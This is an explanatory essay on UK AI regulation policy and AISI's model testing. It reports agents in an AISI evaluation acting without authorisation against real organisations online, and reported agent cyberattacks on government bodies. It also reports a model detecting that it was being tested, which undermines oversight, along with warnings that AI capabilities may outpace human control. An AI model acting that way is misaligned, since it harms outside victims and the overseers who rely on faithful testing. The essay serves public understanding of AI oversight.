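# The UK debate over rebuilding state technical capacity to regulate AI

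## What the old playbook is and what the British state has in place

The United Kingdom has one of the world's best-known government teams for testing advanced artificial intelligence, but no law compels AI developers to submit to the tests. Ministers founded the team, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It studies frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and it sees those models when their developers agree to show them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British AI oversight. The lack of statutory powers for model access is second on the list, after the need to define harms and acceptable risks.

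British governments of both main parties have kept this arrangement for about three years, reasoning that the state should learn more before it legislates. Pressure to change it grew in the autumn of 2026, though those calling for change want quite different things.

### State technical capacity

State technical capacity means a government's ability to understand a technology and act on it for itself, without having to take the sellers' word. It has five parts:

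- skilled staff, such as researchers who can work out whether a model would help an amateur attack a hospital's network;
- access to systems, such as the chance to run a new model before its developer releases it;
- tools and computing power, such as testing software and enough chips to run it many thousands of times against one model;
- legal powers, such as the authority to demand a developer's safety records or to halt a release;
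- coordination, such as a way for the medicines regulator and the financial regulator to discover that the same flawed model sits underneath products in both their sectors.

Britain is strong in staff and testing tools, but it has almost no legal power over frontier developers and depends on others' consent for access to models.

### The 2023 white paper

"The old playbook" is a loose name for how Britain has handled AI since 2023. Existing regulators apply general principles, AI companies make voluntary agreements with the government, and new Acts of Parliament come slowly or not at all. Its main text is a white paper (a formal statement of policy plans) that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government presented to Parliament on 29 March 2023. It came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran AI policy until the government abolished the department in 2026.

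DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) centred on regulating uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Officials saw no sense in labelling all AI in critical infrastructure high-risk, because some of it, such as software that detects superficial scratches on machinery, poses little danger. A chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop should likewise face lighter rules than a similar one used in medical diagnosis. If risk depends on the setting, the bodies that know each setting should regulate AI there. Those bodies already existed, including the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) for medical devices.

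The government gave them five principles to apply:

1. Safety, security and robustness.
2. Appropriate transparency and explainability.
3. Fairness.
4. Accountability and governance.
5. Contestability and redress, meaning that people whom an AI decision harms should have a way to challenge it.

None of the five principles had legal force. Ministers expected to legislate later, "when parliamentary time allows", to give regulators a duty to have due regard to them, but could drop the idea if monitoring showed that regulators were managing without it. The duty would be light, because a regulator that showed it had considered each principle could still decide that its sector needed no action. Three years later, in a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a speaker was still asking for principles of this kind to be backed by an Act of Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

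Ministers decided against creating an AI regulator mainly because they thought existing regulators were better placed to analyse risk and enforce rules in their own fields, and that a new cross-sector body would bring "complexity and confusion" and probably clash with the existing ones. They avoided legislation because they thought rigid requirements could slow innovation and would become outdated, and that the cost of complying with complicated rules would fall hardest on small firms. At the time, the vast majority of digital technology businesses employed fewer than 50 people. Ministers also wanted regulators to consider the risks of not using AI, for instance in health care.

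These arguments are reasonable, and they still hold up fairly well for a hiring tool or a credit-scoring system. But the officials who made them also recorded most of the difficulties that critics have raised since. Research for the white paper found that many regulators lacked technical knowledge of AI and the organisational capacity to use it, and DSIT suggested a shared pool of experts as one remedy. Some regulators worried that they had no legal basis to apply the principles at all. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were unlikely to fall squarely within any one regulator's remit. The government judged it too early to regulate these models specifically, but it promised to monitor them and mentioned a legal requirement to report models above a certain size as one possible way to do so.

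### The 2024 response

DSIT's February 2024 consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), kept the sector-by-sector scheme for most AI. But the government's position on highly capable general-purpose models had changed, and ministers conceded that the scheme might not effectively address some of the risks these models pose.

They explained the problem with an invented case. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's large model trained on biased employment data. The tool rejects a clearly suitable candidate, who brings a discrimination claim. The accountancy firm will usually be legally liable, as will the supplier in limited circumstances. The foreign developer will be hard to hold liable, although it may have been best able to find and fix the bias. The same flaw can affect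 every product built on the model, across many sectors, while each regulator looks only at its own area.

Ministers drew the conclusion that every country would in the end need binding rules for the few companies at the frontier. They suggested picking out those companies by the computing power that went into training a model and by its scores on tests of risky capabilities. Then they set conditions for legislating. The government would have to find that:

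- existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and a targeted remedy was available;
- it could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risk;
- the new rules would reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

None of these conditions has a number or date attached, so a minister who prefers to wait can nearly always say that one remains unmet. The last is particularly hard to meet because it requires confidence about how rules would affect systems that the government, in the same document, said it did not fully understand. Ministers' answer was that AISI would supply the missing knowledge and the law could follow, which is reasonable as long as AISI has access to the models.

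In the response, ministers also announced £10 million to help regulators build AI skills and tools, and asked fourteen bodies, including the communications regulator Ofcom and the Bank of England, to publish their plans for AI by the end of April 2024. Split evenly among the fourteen, the money would come to about £700,000 each.

### Expertise and authority

"The AI Safety Institute is not a regulator," ministers wrote in 2024. If AISI's researchers find a dangerous capability, they can take it up with the developer, suggest safeguards and alert the rest of government. The developer may well listen, but AISI cannot order it to act, despite knowing a great deal about frontier models. The MHRA, as DSIT noted, can require the removal of an unsafe medical device from the market, and serious breaches of the rules can end in criminal prosecution. However, frontier developers mostly sit outside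 the fields where British regulators have such powers.

The weakness is clearest in the institute's access to AI models. Around the first international AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023, leading companies pledged to give the institute priority access to their systems. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had not offered AISI its new Claude Mythos 5.1. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, described the institute's earlier access as patronage that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials now suspected, of the US government. One missed model is thin evidence that the whole arrangement is failing, but it shows that Britain does not control the institute's access.

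Britain has more law that touches AI than its critics sometimes acknowledge, but very little of it applies to model developers as such. In *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), John Buyers, AI partner at the law firm CMS, lists sector laws on matters such as medical devices and financial services, and sweeping emergency legislation such as the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but "nothing framed specifically at frontier models". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had made a bolder claim at the Labour Party conference that September, arguing that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass or outmanoeuvre human control, because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model in the country.

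Buyers thought this overstated the position. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil lawsuit from the owners, not a ban. UK copyright law is also poorly suited to controlling models that companies train in the United States, because it covers copying within the UK. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in the English courts, it abandoned its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

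In mid-October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of essential services. If Parliament passes it, the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, wherever in the world the companies are, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The same week, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry and said it would examine the bill's new protections (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

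Coordination has had less attention than access or law, and the results are modest. The 2023 plan put a central function inside DSIT to track risks across the economy and help regulators work together. By early 2024 the department had recruited a team of data scientists, engineers, economists and lawyers for the risk work. Four of the larger regulators also cooperate through their own Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Yet the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the law as patchy and confused, with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. By then DSIT had been abolished or soon would be. On 23 September, Giacomelli's *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty* (2026) discussed what should come next. The AI minister now writes from the Cabinet Office, but on 30 November the web page carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's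 *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still placed AISI within DSIT.

### Who wants to tear up the playbook

No single person appears to have coined the phrase "old playbook" for British AI policy. People use it when they are impatient with the way things work, but they are impatient about different things.

The ministerial wording closest to "the old playbook" is about cutting red tape. In October 2025 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, spoke of the need to "overhaul the old approaches which have stifled enterprise" in the UK government's *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals*. Matt Clifford, the technology entrepreneur who wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, complained instead about cautious sector regulators. He recommended a more centralised system if those regulators failed to do enough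 to promote innovation, according to Out-Law's *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach*.

Others want the state to require more of companies. The speaker in the Lords debate wanted the principles backed by law, and cited the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI and had called the government's approach "chronically insufficient". The Joint Committee on Human Rights objected that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, much as in the case of Count Your Pennies. The Commons business committee listed ten gaps, including mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop dangerous activity, protection for whistleblowers, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. The last of these concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run or alter and cannot recall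 them afterwards.

Kendall and the human rights committee could both call for an end to the old playbook and still vote against each other on nearly every clause of a bill, so anyone who uses the phrase has to say which part of the approach should go.

### Chronology

- March 2023: the Sunak government announces a Foundation Model Taskforce to build British capability in large AI models, and publishes the white paper.
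- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit and launches the AI Safety Institute.
- February 2024: ministers accept that binding rules for frontier developers will eventually be necessary.
- July 2024: Labour wins power after a manifesto promise to regulate the developers of the most powerful models.
- January 2025: the government endorses all 50 of Clifford's recommendations.
- October 2025: Kendall promises to clear away red tape.
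- June 2026: peers debate an AI regulation bill.
- Summer 2026: Andy Burnham becomes prime minister.
- September 2026: news breaks that AISI has not received an offer of access to Claude Mythos 5.1.
- October 2026: the government adds AI powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.
- 18 November 2026: the Commons business committee publishes its ten gaps.
- 30 November 2026: Burnham calls for an international agreement on human control of AI.
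- Early December 2026: the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejects mandatory outside testing before release.

### Where the argument stands

The last of these events leave the government's direction unclear. Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) urged other nations to rally behind this principle. Burnham also read to the committee from a letter that AISI had sent the day before. In it, AISI warned that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be accelerating development, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). AISI also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human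 control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The domestic response to this strong warning has so far been cautious. Burnham wants a deal in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that a dedicated British law would wait for international agreement. Narayan (2026) had told the Commons business committee in a September letter that the "full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration, but had also ruled out "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Reynolds defended sector-based oversight and warned that further rules could make advanced American systems harder to obtain, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*. This is hard to reconcile with the October clause. Perhaps ministers see a difference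 between a power to test a company when they are worried and a rule that every frontier model must pass a test before release. That difference is real, though it will not satisfy those who want the rule.

There are five positions on what should come next. Ministers mostly favour deeper testing expertise inside government without a general AI law. Their main critics want legal powers over frontier developers and a new regulator to use them. Another group would strengthen the regulators Britain already has. Advocates of civil service reform think none of this will work until Whitehall changes how it hires, pays and organises technical people. Advocates of restraint oppose any new institutions or wider powers. Many people hold more than one of these views.

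Three questions divide them:

- Would binding law cost Britain access to models that companies build abroad?
- Can ministers hold powers flexible enough to keep up with AI and still answer to Parliament for how they use them?
- Should technical experts sit in a government department, in the regulators, or in a body of their own?

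## How fast AI development strains existing rules

All three questions are hard because law and AI change at different speeds. A British law usually takes years to pass, and frontier developers now release stronger models every few months. But the complaint that rules can't keep up covers four separate problems, which need different remedies:

- Parliament can take so long to pass a law that the technology has changed by the time the duties apply.
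- Many rules apply to a product with one known purpose, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses.
- AI agents, which are systems that carry out a chain of steps using tools such as a web browser, can do damage without a person choosing each step.
- Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model once its developer has published it.

### Slow legislation: the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 makes online platforms responsible for tackling illegal content and protecting children. It took a long time to come into force:

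- April 2019: Theresa May's government publishes a white paper on online harms.
- May 2021: ministers publish a draft bill.
- March 2022: the bill enters the House of Commons.
- October 2023: the bill becomes law.
- March 2025: the duties on illegal content take effect.
- July 2025: the duties to protect children take effect.

Nearly six years passed between the Online Harms white paper and the first of the main duties under the Online Safety Act. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the bill was still in the Commons. The bill's drafters had designed it for search engines and services on which users share content with one another, so a chatbot that neither searched the web nor let users share content fell largely outside the Act as passed.

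AISI tracks AI progress partly by the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete by itself, measured by roughly how long they would take a skilled person. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that AISI found this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, newer models had brought the doubling time below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. At one doubling every five months, the length would grow about three and a half times in nine months. Nine months after its 2019 white paper, the government had not published even an initial response to the consultation.

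To compare the two over longer periods, divide the number of months by the doubling time and raise two to that power.

| Stage of the Online Safety Act | Months | Growth in task length, doubling every 8 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper to Act | 54 | about 110 times | about 1,800 times |
| Act to first main duties | 17 | about 4 times | about 11 times |

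These multiples are illustrations, not forecasts, since no one knows how long either rate will last. They show that a technical threshold written into a white paper, such as a score on a particular test, would probably be badly out of date before it became binding. Even the delay between an Act passing and its duties taking effect is long enough for a threshold to become outdated.

A law on frontier AI might not take six years, as the Online Safety Act did. That Act covered a huge number of services and raised difficult questions about free speech, whereas a frontier bill might cover a handful of companies. Parliament can also move quickly when ministers want it to. It passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 within a week of the bill's introduction. In 2024 Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful developers, but it has still not introduced a general AI bill, so parliamentary procedure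 can't explain the delay.

AI models that can complete longer tasks do not necessarily cause proportionately more harm, because harm also depends on who uses the models and how well their targets defend themselves. A law about conduct can also last much longer than one about a particular technology. For example, Britain still prosecutes hackers under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

### Rules that depend on a product's purpose

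Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its manufacturer intends. A company that sells a program for spotting tumours on scans has to meet the regulations' safety requirements. A company that offers a general chatbot and makes no medical claims for it usually does not, even though some users will describe their symptoms to the chatbot and act on the answer.

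The rule still works when a firm further along the supply chain markets the same chatbot as a diagnostic assistant, because that firm has given it a medical purpose and takes on a manufacturer's duties. Ministers had this approach in mind in 2023 when they chose to regulate uses of AI. But the firm must then show the safety of a component that it did not build and that the developer may later update. Each new version can also bring uses that nobody has assessed, so faster releases make the problem worse.

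### Agents that act without instructions

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 is Britain's main law against hacking. Its basic offence requires a person to cause a computer to do something with the intention of gaining access, and to know that the access is unauthorised. A criminal who uses an AI agent as a tool to break into a hospital's network meets every part of that test. But if a user gives an agent a harmless goal and it breaks into someone's system along the way, the user neither intended the break-in nor knew about it. A further offence covers reckless damage, but it also requires the person to know that the act was unauthorised.

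The *Incident Report* that the AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 4 August 2026 describes a cyber security challenge that its staff ran 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. The security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the 8 per cent rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. The incident shows that agents can do this without being told to attack outsiders, and that a specialist government team can fail to prevent it.

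Breese cited other reports from that autumn that agents from American frontier labs had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The Australian report concerned an OpenAI agent and a public health body, while the Canadian one relied on a research firm that said agents had tried to hack a government website. The reports reached Westminster at about the same time that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly, resigned. The reports and his resignation increased the pressure on ministers to legislate.

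Breese described the agents as behaving unpredictably, which suggests that nobody had ordered the attacks. This is harder to establish than the attacks themselves, because an agent obeying a malicious user and one acting without such orders can look identical to the victim. Telling them apart requires the user's instructions and the agent's logs. Developers usually hold those records, and Britain has no general law requiring them to share them with AISI.

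### Open-weight models and recalls

The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 allow authorities to order the recall of a dangerous consumer product. If a talking toy with a built-in chatbot turned out to be unsafe, shops could stop selling it and parents could return it. It is doubtful whether the regulations cover an open-weight model released as a free download, and a recall would achieve little even if they did. The developer and hosting sites could take down their copies, but those on private machines would still work, and the people who hold them can remove the safeguards.

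The law can still apply to people who use a model after its weights are published. A bank that builds a lending tool on open weights has to follow the same financial rules as any other bank. Parliament can also make it a crime to possess or supply an especially harmful version. Ministers proposed an offence of this kind in February 2025 for AI tools optimised to produce child sexual abuse images. Such offences deter people and help the police, but they can't undo a release, so the best time to control a model is before it is published.

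Open weights also benefit the state, because British researchers can examine an open model without its developer's permission. This matters because the government's access to closed models depends on developers' consent. A ban on open releases would therefore remove some technical capacity along with the risk.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, detected an incident on the night of 26 November 2026 and took a range of online services down as a precaution. Two days later it confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to gain unauthorised access to its systems (Pylas, 2026, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Payments continued throughout. The online platform for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, returned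 on 2 December, while those for pensions and disability payments remained offline (Semblen, *UK DWP cyber-attack*).

The role of AI is much less clear. In *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, Martin (2026) noticed that Burnham's wording changed within a single answer to MPs. He began by saying that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, and ended by "confirming" an AI-enabled attack. Downing Street's statement the same day used the weaker wording. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told the Commons that the department believed the attack was malicious and AI-enabled.

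By 1 December the government had not said what the AI did, named a suspect or identified the agency that made the assessment. It had not explained how the attackers got in either, according to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026). DWP had found no evidence of data theft, though some of the affected systems held personal data. Speed is a reasonable clue to AI involvement but not proof, because hackers have used fast automated tools for decades. For now, AI's part in the attack is a suspicion, though the people who hold it have seen more of the evidence than the public has.

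Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The transcript Byrne published doesn't include the underlying numbers. Some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, but a jump that large would be hard to explain by that alone. The centre had described a marked rise shortly before the DWP attack, but stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that basic security was the right defence.

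This weakens the attack as an argument for a frontier AI law. Breaking into a government department is already a serious crime. If the attackers used an old security hole, closing it would have done more good than a new duty on model developers. Martin noted that in January the government admitted that its approach to its own cyber security had failed and that it could not meet its target of securing every government organisation against known vulnerabilities by 2030.

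The attack exposed a gap in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers services such as health, energy and water but not government services. According to the Prime Minister's Office, ministers will table an amendment that commits them to review whether the bill should cover government services too.

The quicker responses needed no new law. Burnham ordered an investigation into the attack and a review of every department's defences. The Budget had already provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Narayan, the AI minister, advised people to open a second bank account in case of further attacks, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026).

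### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter dated 29 November, three days after DWP detected the attack. They discussed a larger concern, the use of AI to build AI. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

They supported this with company figures reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). AI led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. The Anthropic figure is more telling because it shows how quickly the division of work changed. OpenAI's figure shows heavy use of agents, but not how much they sped up the research.

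The directors also told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Testing is also a problem, because in 85 per cent of AISI's runs OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected that it was being tested. If AI does more of the development while people become less able to monitor it, mistakes could pass from one generation of models to the next before anyone notices. The directors concluded that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain" about this.

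The directors wrote that it was highly uncertain how far recursive self-improvement would go, including whether AI could ever build better AI unaided. Some of the coverage was less cautious. The Straits Times quoted the letter as saying that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those words come after Burnham has finished quoting and appear to be the Prime Minister's own.

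The letter's warning also points to a problem that faster legislation would not solve. Parliament could require developers to keep their models under reliable control, but if nobody knows how to do that, a company could comply only by not building the model. Companies could meet a duty to test models or report incidents, but the underlying problem would remain. Anyone who accepts the warning should therefore be clear about whether they want a law that reveals risks or one that stops development until researchers can deal with them.

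Burnham responded with four principles for an international agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the labs;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

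Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The G20 leaders do not meet in Britain until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long to act. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months on AISI's measure, it would grow about fivefold before the summit.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The difficulty of choosing when to regulate is much older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it fairly easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British inquiry into the motor car, whose members thought the main problem was dust from untarred roads.

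British ministers held back in 2024 because of the first half of the dilemma. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the Substack writer oliritchie concedes that the 2024 case for regulation relied heavily on hypothetical capabilities, but argues that those capabilities now exist. The second half has become more serious, because restricting a model becomes more disruptive with each business or public service that comes to rely on it.

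More technical capacity clearly helps with the first half. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) presents AISI as a way to bring technical knowledge into government decisions, while many other governments still depend on companies to regulate themselves. AISI's work on cyber tasks supports this. By February, AISI had identified a faster trend, nine months before the November surge in reported attacks. Ministers could have used that time to protect vulnerable departments, though no one can say whether this would have saved DWP until investigators establish how the attackers got in.

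Testers can find out only so much in advance. Companies control much of the evidence, and Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted a lot of what an outside evaluator had published about its use of AI in safety work. Laboratory tests also measure what a model can do much better than they predict how millions of people will use it. Effects on jobs or mental health may emerge only after wide adoption, however many scientists the government employs.

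Technical capacity helps less with the second half of the dilemma. A government can understand a model perfectly and still lack the power to change it, or be unwilling to accept the consequences of doing so. Skilled staff can help by designing narrower rules and spotting those that have stopped working. This is close to Collingridge's own advice to rely less on forecasts and prefer decisions that are easy to correct. That advice implies that open-weight releases need particular care, because nobody can reverse them, and that a law with a built-in review date is safer than a permanent one.

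AI may be easier to correct than the motor car in one respect. Developers replace their models every few months, so a government that fails to regulate one generation can still set conditions for the next. Britain's roads took decades to build and would take decades to rebuild. But this advantage of AI shrinks if AI-led research shortens the time between generations.

### Laws that already apply to AI

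The strain may well be less serious than all this suggests, because Britain's general laws apply whatever technology someone uses. A criminal who uses a cloned voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings commits fraud under the Fraud Act 2006, just as he would if he imitated the voice himself. Negligence does not require intent, so it can cover some incidents involving AI agents that the Computer Misuse Act misses. A company that deploys an agent without reasonable care may have to compensate people for the harm it could have foreseen. The victim would still have to show what the company did wrong and that this caused the loss, which is hard without the company's records.

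It can take years to settle whether existing law applies to a foreign AI company. In 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition firm, more than £7.5 million for collecting images of people in Britain without a lawful basis. Clearview argued that British law did not apply to it and won at a tribunal in 2023, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in October 2025. Although data protection law was in place from the start, that ruling came more than three years after the fine, and a frontier model may have had several successors in that time.

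In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. On that point the court needed no AI-specific law, because the Equality Act 2010 already required public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups.

These laws work best against harms AI is already causing, where there is an identifiable victim and a defendant a British court can reach. They also deter some careless behaviour. They are much less useful against the loss of control that AISI's directors described, since compensation is little help after a catastrophe. Even in ordinary cases, a public body may lack the information it needs to comply with these laws. South Wales Police, for example, could not check the facial recognition software's training data for bias because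 the manufacturer had kept details of the data confidential.

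## The government's case for expert testing without a general AI law

Ministers accept that existing law doesn't cover every danger from AI. They argue that the state should understand those dangers for itself, strengthen the country's defences, and pass new laws only where it can show a specific need. Narayan, the AI minister, has made this case most fully, and AISI is his main evidence that the approach works.

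### Expertise before legislation

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan (2026) took his model from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with just four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that protecting people takes institutions with deep expertise as well as laws.

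The example also supports his critics' case. The Factory Act 1833 allowed inspectors to enter mills, make rules for them and fine their owners. AISI has far more staff than the first inspectorate, but it has no such powers over AI developers.

Narayan wants expertise inside the state mainly because developers have a financial interest in how their models are assessed. A company knows its own model best, but it loses money if it finds a reason to delay the release. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on the day of the speech, Narayan (2026) said that Britain could not rely solely on the companies to assess and manage the risks.

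At the Labour conference in September, *Fortune* asked Narayan about former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "The risks have only grown, so testing is good but clearly insufficient," he replied, according to *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026). He also wanted countries to harden their defences. A hospital with good security is harder to attack, even with a model built in a country where British law has no force. The need may be urgent, since the National Cyber Security Centre has said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to *The Straits Times*.

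Narayan says "We will legislate wherever necessary", and the laws he often cites each deal with a particular harm. He told the Imperial audience that he was proud to have banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. In December 2025 he cited to MPs the new offence covering AI models optimised for child sexual abuse (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025). A court can recognise these harms without deciding what counts as a frontier model. When an MP asked in 2026 how the government was making AI development responsible, Narayan listed AISI, a wider industry of firms that check claims about AI systems, and "robust regulation at the point of use" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*).

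How convincing this argument is depends largely on which risks worry you most. In September Narayan put cyberattacks first. He was also concerned about AI tools spreading the means to make biological and chemical weapons, and about models going beyond their instructions, but he thought it took "quite significant and severe" logical leaps to see that last problem as a threat to human existence. Better defences are a sensible response to hackers and pathogens, but a much weaker one to a model that its own developer can't control, because that risk depends on how the developer builds the model and whether anyone can make the company stop.

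By 30 November Burnham was warning of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human direction. That is closer to the risk Narayan had ranked last than to the risks ministers designed their policy around. If ministers now believe Burnham's warning, they need to explain better why that policy still fits.

### Whether copyright law already bans frontier AI

At a *Politico* event during the Labour conference, Narayan claimed that copyright law had in effect banned superintelligence, and added that Britain also lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system. The copyright claim was one of his reasons for refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

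John Buyers of CMS thought the minister had overstated the law, but he offered Breese a more charitable reading, in which Narayan was describing how difficult and expensive it is to obtain rights over the huge datasets that training requires. A developer that owns or licenses its material can lawfully train a model in Britain. Gregor Schmid, a partner at the law firm Taylor Wessing, pointed out that superintelligence has no legal definition and said he knew of no leading case on training AI with copyright material.

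The Getty Images case is a bigger problem for Narayan's argument. After Getty dropped its claim about training, it argued that Stability AI had committed "secondary infringement", which covers dealing in infringing copies. The High Court rejected this because the model did not store Getty's pictures. On that reasoning, a company can train a model in California and sell access to it in Britain without committing secondary infringement.

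The argument that a shortage of data centres is a safeguard is no stronger, because ministers are trying to end the shortage. Narayan put Britain's capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts and said he wanted it to grow by the end of the decade, so that the country would have a minimum of its own AI capability. The government's own estimate was already 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024, with a forecast of 3.3 to 6.3 gigawatts by 2030.

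This removes one reason for thinking that a frontier law would be redundant. It does not defeat the wider case for testing and targeted laws, which never depended on copyright.

### How AISI tests a model

AISI's work on a new model runs through five stages.

1. **Access.** The developer of a closed model agrees to let AISI use it, normally through a remote connection and often for a short period before release. Some developers also supply a version with its safeguards switched off, so that testers can see what the model could do if someone got around them. AISI can simply download an open-weight model. In February 2025 ministers said the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and share its research with allies, as Parallel Parliament (2025) recorded.
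2. **Choice of tests.** Staff decide what they need to know. They might test whether the model can break into a network, help with dangerous biology, or act against its instructions. They also attack the safeguards, looking for prompts that make the model answer requests it should refuse.
3. **Test runs.** The model attempts each task many times, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.
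4. **Comparison.** Researchers set the results beside those of earlier models and, where they can, beside the time a skilled person would need.
5. **Findings.** The results go to the developer and to the parts of government that need them. AISI publishes some of its work, but it holds back details that would help attackers or reveal a company's secrets.

The developer then decides whether to fix the problem and ask AISI to test again, delay the release, or release the model unchanged. It can also mention the results in its safety documents, though AISI does not certify any model as safe.

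Much of the testing uses Inspect, a software framework that AISI built and released as open source in May 2024. An Inspect test has three main parts: a set of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the result. In a simple hacking test, the task might be to find a secret string of text on a practice server. The solver gives the model a command line inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer system, and lets it try one command after another. The scorer checks whether the model has found the string. Inspect logs every step, so researchers can see whether the model hacked the server or happened to find a shortcut.

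Inspect is open source, so a university or another government can run the same test in the same way, and a developer can check AISI's method. This is useful because small differences in set-up can change the score. But outsiders cannot repeat every result, because AISI keeps some of its most sensitive tasks private. Publishing them could help criminals or let developers train models on the answers.

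Running the tests safely has proved difficult. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the August incident in which its agents acted against real people and organisations. It resumed most testing at the end of September with tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a new process for designing tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre helped with the changes. The pause shows that when expertise is concentrated in a single team, the state loses much of its independent view of the most dangerous capabilities if that team has to stop.

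### AISI's size and budget

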